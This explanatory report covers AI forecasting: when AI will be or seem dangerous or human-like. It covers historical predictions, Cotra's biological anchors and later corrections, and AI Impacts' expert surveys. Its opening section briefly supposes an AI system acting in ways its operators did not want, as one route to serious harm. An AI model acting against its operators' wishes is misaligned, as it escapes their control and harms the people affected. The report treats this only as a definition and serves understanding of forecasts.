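# When AI will seem dangerous or human-like: forecast dates, their revisions, and the gap between capability and public perception

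## What would it mean for an AI to seem dangerous or human-like?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do what people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation or writing a program. Most of the AI that the public encounters runs on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies offer them as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents, which carry out work on a computer with little supervision. Forecasters estimate when such systems will reach stated levels of ability. Psychologists and pollsters study whether people see these systems as something like a person, and whether they fear them.

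One widespread view holds that present computers are far from a dangerous level of capability and that people will come to see AI differently only over several years. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other. Researchers can check the capability claim by testing what systems can do, and the perception claim by surveying people year after year. If a system can already cripple a power grid and hardly anybody knows, the capability claim is false, but the perception claim may still be true. If a harmless chatbot frightens most of the country next month, the perception claim is false.

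### Being and seeming

An AI system is dangerous if it can do serious harm, either because someone uses it for that purpose or because it acts in ways its operators did not want. It seems dangerous if people believe it can do such harm. People must choose how much harm counts as serious, and some AI developers do this in advance by defining capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards.

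"Human-like" is a looser term than "dangerous". It can mean that a machine matches people's abilities, which tests can measure, or that it has understanding and feelings as people do, for which there is no agreed test. Whether a machine seems human-like depends on the observer, who often has little evidence except how it talks.

An AI can seem human without being dangerous. A friendly chatbot, for example, may do little harm in ordinary use. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that the time people spent with Claude had almost no relationship with their well-being. This is weak evidence that chatbots do little harm, because Anthropic was studying its own product, the users rated themselves, and a survey of this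 kind cannot separate the effects of a chatbot from the sort of person who uses one. Users aged 18 to 24 also rated their own capabilities 0.27 points lower on a five-point scale in September than in March, though Anthropic found no evidence that changes in their use of Claude explained the drop.

A program that looks for security holes can be dangerous without seeming human. It reads source code and lists the flaws, with instructions for exploiting each one. It has no name and makes no small talk, but a thief could use it to get into a hospital's records. A program that calls a pensioner in her grandson's voice and asks for bail money is dangerous because it seems human. A spam filter is neither dangerous nor human-like, because nobody confides in it and its worst mistake is usually a lost email.

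An AI that seems dangerous may not be, or may be dangerous in a different way than people think. In late January 2026, Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents as members, caught the public's attention. Security researchers then found that its databases were unsecured and that people had directed much of the activity. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND took the episode as a sign of how fast agents were improving and of how easily talk about them goes beyond the evidence. An AI can also be dangerous without seeming so to the public, because the public hasn't seen it yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them.

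### Four dates for one ability

Four dates matter for any ability that AI might gain. The capability date is when systems have the ability. The specialist date is when people who study AI for a living believe that systems have it, and the public date is when most of the public believes so. The institutional date is when governments, courts, schools or firms act on it. These dates can come in any order; a parliament, for example, can ban something before any machine can do it.

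The lag compares two of them:

lag = public date − capability date

A positive lag means perception is behind capability, and a negative lag means perception is ahead. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Ability | Capability date | Specialist date | Public date | Institutional date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a new medicine unaided | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 | 2037 | 2034 − 2030 = +4 years |
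| Running a company unaided | 2036 | 2037 | 2028 | 2030 | 2028 − 2036 = −8 years |

In the medicine case, machines have the ability for four years while most people do not believe it. In the company case, most people believe for eight years that machines have an ability they lack, and lawmakers act on that belief six years early. Until both dates have passed, we can only bound the lag. If systems have had an ability for three years and most people still doubt it, the lag is at least three years. If no machine ever gains the ability, we cannot calculate a lag and can say only that people believed in an ability machines never had.

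People sometimes say that "capability lags perception", meaning that AI can do less than the public believes. This report calls that a negative lag, because it counts a lag as positive when perception trails capability. Commentators argue the opposite just as often. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* takes the first view, arguing that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that the press has repeated its warnings of extinction without examining the basis for them. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI work at Tesla and OpenAI, takes the second. In remarks reported in Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), he described a growing gap in people's understanding of what AI can do, and said that many base their opinion on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Both could be right, because each ability has its own lag. People may credit a chatbot with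 feelings it lacks and, in the same year, underrate its skill at breaking into computers.

The view that danger is far off and opinion slow to change does not determine whether the lag is positive or negative either. If the public will change its mind in five years, the lag is −5 years if dangerous systems are ten years away and +3 years if they are two years away.

All four dates are less precise than a single year suggests. The capability date, for example, depends on the success rate required. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found broad, gradual improvement and few sudden jumps. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third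 quarter of 2025. A 60% threshold would put the capability date in 2024 at the latest, while a 95% threshold had not been reached when the data ended.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, deals with this by stating the success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR estimates how long human experts need for each task, fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to that time, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not mean the system can work alone for two hours. AI agents are typically several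 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. So the question of when AI will be as able as a person has different answers for different abilities.

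The specialist date has a similar problem, because specialists disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than those at frontier companies.

The public date depends much on what the pollster asks. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, who have a stake in high expectations. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030. The difference nearly vanished when the question was about present systems. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group in the same study thought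 that AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Only beliefs about what AI does now can establish a public date, because beliefs about what it will do are forecasts.

Institutions may wait for effects they can see. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the essayist Hanania says he thinks the prediction that AI would improve very fast has come true, but he sees little sign so far that it will transform the world, as was also predicted. A long wait would have precedent, since electricity took decades to reshape manufacturing after it had clearly beaten steam, as a commentary in Fast Company Middle East notes. Someone who judges AI by changes in daily life may be right about those changes and still be years behind on what AI can do.

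### The vocabulary of forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Useful timelines spread probability over many years, and forecasters commonly summarize them with a median or modal date. The median date is the year by which the forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of having reached that level. The modal date is the single most likely year. The mode is often earlier than the median because AI could reach the level many decades later than expected, but only a few years earlier.

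A forecast's modal date can differ from its median date. For example, a hypothetical forecast might assign 10% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years. The modal date is 2028, the most likely single year. The median date is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50% (10 + 20 + 12 + 9 = 51).

Newspapers have confused modal forecasts with median ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, kept to 2027 because Kokotajlo thought that was the most likely single year (his mode) for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the launch that his median had already moved to 2028. When the group later published new estimates, several newspapers compared the old mode with the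 new median, and so counted the difference between the two measures as a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them.

A conditional forecast gives a date on the assumption that something happens at all. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on short-range questions, how likely it is that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and in which year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. A forecaster who holds both views gives a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than even odds. The experts' conditional forecast reached 75% in 2065, which makes 60% overall,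 so the unconditional median lies somewhere between those years. Because the question was about what panelists will agree on, the result is strictly a specialist date.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work, but every forecast fills in the details differently. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey two decades ago found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in use, and when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, their critics largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether to call it general intelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) counts Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among those who entertain the idea that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI.

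The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasting site Metaculus includes seeming human in its criteria for AGI, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces. Among other things, the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person.

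Surveys of AI researchers use two further terms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as achieved when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. The definitions are similar, but the survey's median forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. This gap surprised Grace and colleagues and may come partly from the wording.

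Matching dates can mislead as badly as dates that are far apart. The median superforecaster on the institute's panel also answered 2047, but for AGI, so the panel and the AI researchers don't agree. HLMI must do every task, including plumbing, more cheaply than a person. The institute's AGI doesn't have to do plumbing and can cost five times as much as a person, and the 2047 forecast assumes that the panel will at some point agree that AGI has arrived. Anyone who expects HLMI by 2047 should expect a machine that meets the institute's standard of ability by then at the latest, and probably much sooner.

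## How were arrival dates estimated before large language models, and how did those estimates turn out?

Before large language models, people who predicted when advanced AI would arrive mostly relied on their own sense of how research was going. Later, some instead calculated when computers would match the brain. The famous guesses of the 1950s and 1960s were too early. The most detailed calculation, from 2020, now looks more likely to have been too late.

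### Four early predictions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program could do this in 2000, but large language models managed it in the 2020s, roughly 25 years late.

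Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. So he dated the capability and public acceptance of machine thinking to the same year.

Turing was right about the hardware. A storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits is 125 megabytes, and an ordinary home computer in 2000 had far more than that on its disk. He had expected programming to be the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away (1,000 × 365 × 50 × 60 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹). He suggested a quicker method, which was to write a program like a child's mind and then teach it. The systems that eventually did well at his game learned from text, which is closer to this second method.

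Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, when that period ended, companies were selling expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to one narrow job, such as checking that the parts of a computer order fitted together.

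I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine had anything close to that range of abilities. Good's error counts for less than Simon's because he claimed only better than even odds.

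In *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then, AI research had gone through an "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest that followed earlier promises.

People quote these predictions partly because they failed. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, surveyed several dozen computer scientists. Hardly anyone quotes their answers, though most of them apparently predicted, correctly, that human-level AI would take more than forty years.

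### A database of predictions

A fairer test would include predictions regardless of whether they turned out to be wrong. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, had compiled it by searching the literature. Of these predictions, 95 included a date for AI with human-like abilities.

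Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with 50% odds if the forecaster gave one. For a survey he used the median answer, so a poll of dozens of scientists counted the same as one journalist's guess.

Forecasters' predicted arrival dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. This range accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

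A cynical explanation is that predicting AI in twenty years makes a forecaster look relevant now, and nobody can check the prediction until the forecaster has retired. But an honest forecaster can also keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will put the median arrival date 23 years away (0.97²³ ≈ 0.50), and will give that answer every year until AI arrives.

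Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and they rejected the idea.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers that gave 2047 for HLMI, reported the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). She explained that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster arrived at the date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. Good, Kurzweil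 and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Brad Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, did not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' fields. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results.

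| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. People who think AGI is close are presumably more likely to take up AGI research, so that group's optimism may come more from who joins it than from what its members have learned. The table can't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet passed.

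The correction does not affect one of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone predicting human-level AI does it a few times in a career and gets no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala advised forecasters to break the question into parts and build a model. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which Armstrong and Sotala later wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined five such predictions and again found models better than expert judgement.

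### Measuring the brain in computer terms

Computing power was the obvious thing to model because engineers had tracked its growth for decades. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a job is measured in total FLOP.

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ instructions a second to do the retina's image processing. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

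In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its neural connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second at every connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that by about 2020.

In 2020 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card, the RTX 3080, that did about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Instructions and FLOP are not quite the same, but Moravec's forecast was within a factor of about three of this figure, years before the date he forecast. Kurzweil's was too high by a factor of several hundred.

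Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) made a more careful estimate for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. One of his methods multiplies the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, by 0.1 to 1 signals a second and by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

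The condition "given the right software" assumes a lot. According to Armstrong and Sotala, people predict progress fairly well when it needs only work and money, but not when it needs a new idea. Anyone who argues that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is assuming that no new idea is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that forecasters often didn't justify this assumption.

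### Cotra's biological anchors

Estimates of the brain's speed can be used to gauge what it might take to run an existing mind, but the larger expense in modern AI is training, when a program adjusts itself over vast amounts of data. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that her work might contain errors and did not represent the foundation's official view.

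She first estimated how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew the amount, so she took six guesses from biology, which she called "anchors", and gave each a weight. The figures below come from *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
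| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A model with the brain's processing power, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
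| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether an adjustment made the model better or worse. The effect shows almost at once when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take months to show when it is learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

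The anchors involve a good deal of judgement. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher. She raised it partly because human technology is usually less efficient than nature's, and partly because a requirement that low would have meant that projects at the time already had a substantial chance of success.

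Next she projected how much computation the best-funded developer could buy. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. From 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. These combine as follows:

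affordable computation = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms since 2020

The probability that developers can afford to train a transformative model by a given year is the probability that training requires less computation than they can afford that year. It is calculated by multiplying each anchor's weight by the share of its range that lies below the affordable amount, then adding the results. Subtracting the previous year's total gives the probability that the model first becomes affordable in that year.

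As a simplified example, suppose that the largest affordable run in 2025 costs $1 billion and is worth 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms (both round numbers for illustration), and that each anchor is either exactly right at its median or useless. By 2040, computation is 64 times cheaper, algorithms are 64 times better, and spending is 181 times higher. Together, these make the affordable run about 740,000 times larger, or 7 × 10³² FLOP. That is enough for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so the probability by 2040 is 5% + 15% = 20%.

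In 2041 the affordable training run reaches 1.8 × 10³³ FLOP and passes the genome anchor, which raises the total probability by 10 percentage points to 30%. Spending is now $256 billion, close to 1% of US GDP, and stays there. Cheaper chips and better algorithms then take the run past the medium-horizon anchor in 2047. The total rises to 60%, so the median date in this version is 2047.

Cotra's model spreads each anchor over a wide range, so its probability of arrival rises smoothly, from about 8% by 2030 to 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the probabilities were too high for the next few years, because building a system takes more than being able to pay for the computation, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found another route by then.

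Two years later, Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected.

### Which part of the forecast went wrong

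It is too early to judge Cotra's date, but several of her inputs can now be compared with real values. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes that comparison using a 2025 assessment by John Crox and figures from Epoch AI. It reports that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation. Her large error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Adjusted for better algorithms, the computation available to developers grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected.

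Cotra acknowledged that she had done very little research on algorithms. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 program had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not yet aim directly at a transformative model, as they could at a narrow benchmark. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain, than on easy ones like matching the 2012 program.

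The error matters because growth compounds. If the affordable run in the simplified calculation grows 10.7-fold a year from 2025, and we ignore the limit on spending, it passes the medium-horizon anchor in 2033 instead of 2047. Crox made a similar correction to a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's work to include AI speeding up its own development. The corrected inputs moved Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030.

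Good general forecasters would not have caught the error. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, put superforecasters' 2022 answers into Cotra's model without changing her anchors. The probability fell to about 3% by 2030 and 20% by 2050, because the superforecasters expected affordable computation to grow more slowly than Cotra did.

One important input to Cotra's model was badly wrong, and correcting it moves the model's date much earlier. Alexander concludes that the original date was about twenty years too late, but that is premature because transformative AI hasn't arrived, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 for AGI.

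### Objections to the method

A deeper criticism is that enough computing power doesn't give researchers a method for building AI. Turing's prediction is a good example, since by 2000 the hardware was ready but nobody knew how to write the program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made this criticism of Cotra, according to Alexander's earlier review, *Bio Anchors*. Yudkowsky thinks AI advances through changes of method whose timing nobody can predict, such as the move from hand-written logic to chess programs that searched through possible moves, and later to deep learning. In his view, knowing the amount of computation in a brain is therefore little help in predicting when the next change will come.

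Defenders of the approach reply that a lack of computing power often held methods back. Epoch AI points out that researchers had proposed many deep learning techniques decades before computers were fast enough to make them work well. Alexander adds that progress since 2020 has come largely from bigger data centres, as Cotra assumed, without a change of method as large as Yudkowsky seemed to predict.

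The closest candidate is the arrival around 2024 of models that do better by using more computation on each answer. Alexander thinks this change is too small to count, but *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 reply, treats it as exactly the sort Yudkowsky had in mind. The reply makes a fair point about recent progress, but Cotra's basic assumption has held up better over these six years than her critics expected. That assumption could still fail if AI needs an idea that nobody has had.

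People who expect AI to take a long time should be careful about citing Yudkowsky's objection, because he used it to argue that Cotra's date was too late. He reasoned that researchers facing a thirty-year wait would look hard for a shortcut.

Another objection is that the anchors, which range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a factor of ten trillion, are too far apart to be informative. The evolution anchor also assumes that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode worm. Alexander answers that the extremes roughly cancel, and that the dates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like model with a horizon of hours to days. The 2026 reply compares this to an economist's growth forecast that includes a chance of the Second Coming and an equal chance of aliens sharing their technology. Even if the two cancelled, their inclusion would give a prime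 minister reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

That is a fair criticism of how Cotra chose the anchors, but the choice affects the date less when computation grows faster. Getting from the lowest anchor to the highest takes 33 years at the 2.5-fold annual growth that the simplified calculation uses before spending reaches its limit, and less than 13 years at 10.7-fold growth.

Cotra based her allowance for machines being less efficient than brains partly on comparisons between dialysis machines and kidneys, and between solar panels and leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, noticed that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, they are weak evidence of how good AI algorithms were in 2020, which Cotra needed to know.

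### Today's training runs beside the anchors

GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra published, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. For later models, only outside estimates are available. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* gives about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and more than 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, but these figures are rough because they come from a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's estimates. If the largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, they now use close to 10²⁷ FLOP. That is the recent growth rate, not counting improvements in algorithms.

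A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is a tenth of the lifetime anchor, which is the lowest of the six. But the anchors assume 2020 algorithms, and a FLOP achieves more now. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year, then after six years the run is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about seventy times the lifetime anchor. At Cotra's slower rate, it is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or half the lifetime anchor.

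On the faster estimate, developers have gone well past the lifetime anchor without causing anything like a second Industrial Revolution. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra never thought likely, but it is almost no evidence about the others. The short-horizon anchor is still more than a hundred times larger than today's training runs, although at 10.7-fold growth a year, runs would reach it in only about two more years.

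The comparison is a poor guide to what present systems can do. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but, if the estimates are right, took less computation to train. Cotra was estimating the computation needed to train AI that could transform the world economy. A system trained with much less could do serious harm, so the anchors are not thresholds for danger.

### Do past failures discredit present forecasts?

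Failed forecasts of AGI can't help us choose between 2030 and 2130 as its arrival date, because every forecast of a date before 2030 will have failed in either case. This weakens the common argument that experts have promised AI within twenty years since the 1950s, so their successors are probably wrong too.

However, the long wait is some evidence if we have nothing else to go on. If all we know about a project is that it has failed for n years, a rule from the mathematician Laplace gives it an m / (n + m + 1) chance of success within the next m years. By 2020, researchers had been trying for 64 years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave AI its name, so the rule gives a 30/95, or 32%, chance of success by 2050.

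Davidson's more careful forecast of this kind gave a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His median was therefore after 2100, while Cotra's was 2052, according to an Epoch AI review reproduced by Longterm Wiki. This method is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the state of the technology, but it stops making sense once there is direct evidence of how close the technology is.

We have good reason to trust a forecast less if the forecaster has been wrong several times or if it rests on intuition, as Simon's did. The early failures are weaker evidence against a forecast built from parts that other people can check. Simon's critics had to wait until 1985 to test his forecast, but Crox could find and replace the faulty number in Cotra's model within five years.

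Some people made the opposite mistake and underestimated future technology. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who supposedly declared that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. Turing thought that people similarly underrated computers because the thousands of machines they had seen were each ugly and useful for only one thing, and they assumed that all machines had to be that way.

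Even a thoroughly bad forecasting record would not justify a late date, because AI could come much later or much sooner than unreliable forecasters expect. Armstrong and Sotala therefore called for more uncertainty rather than later dates. The growth of computing power since 2020 suggests that adding ten years to Cotra's median from that year, out of caution after the failures of Simon and Minsky, would have made the forecast worse.

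## What do AI researchers expect, and how have their answers moved?

The longest-running survey of AI researchers' forecasts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has carried out four times since 2016. Over that time, researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, has moved from 2061 to 2042. But a very similar question in the same survey gives a median of 2098, so the forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded.

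### How the survey works

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. It began with two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 added three conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors that year, and that 18,459 of the addresses worked. After a small trial comparing paid with unpaid invitations, the team offered everyone $50. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

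The survey randomly assigns people to the HLMI question or the one about full automation of labour. Both questions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The HLMI question is also conditional on science continuing without major disruption. People assigned to the full automation question first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and finally estimate a date for the automation of all occupations.

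Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the event has happened. The other half estimate the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for full automation.

AI Impacts then draws a curve through each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves whose shape depends on two numbers, and picks the curve F that makes this sum as small as possible:

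(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here, t is a number of years and p is the probability the person assigned to it. The aggregate forecast for each year is the mean of the individual curves, and the median date is the year that mean reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers' curves give HLMI a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving by 2047. The aggregate is 50%, even though the researchers disagree widely.

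### The dates in each wave

The first three rows of dates come from Grace and colleagues. The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest wave. AI Impacts published that wave's results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Median date for full automation of labour | Gap |
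|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2022 wave, a difference probably due to rounding. The number of respondents fell after 2023 partly because of how AI Impacts counted them. In 2024 it contacted 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

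AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years, and those surveyed in 2024 expected it in 18. Eight years passed between those surveys, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. Only one year of that shift came between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The date moved 13 years from 2022 to 2023 and another five in the following 14 months. ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters about the risks of AI came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

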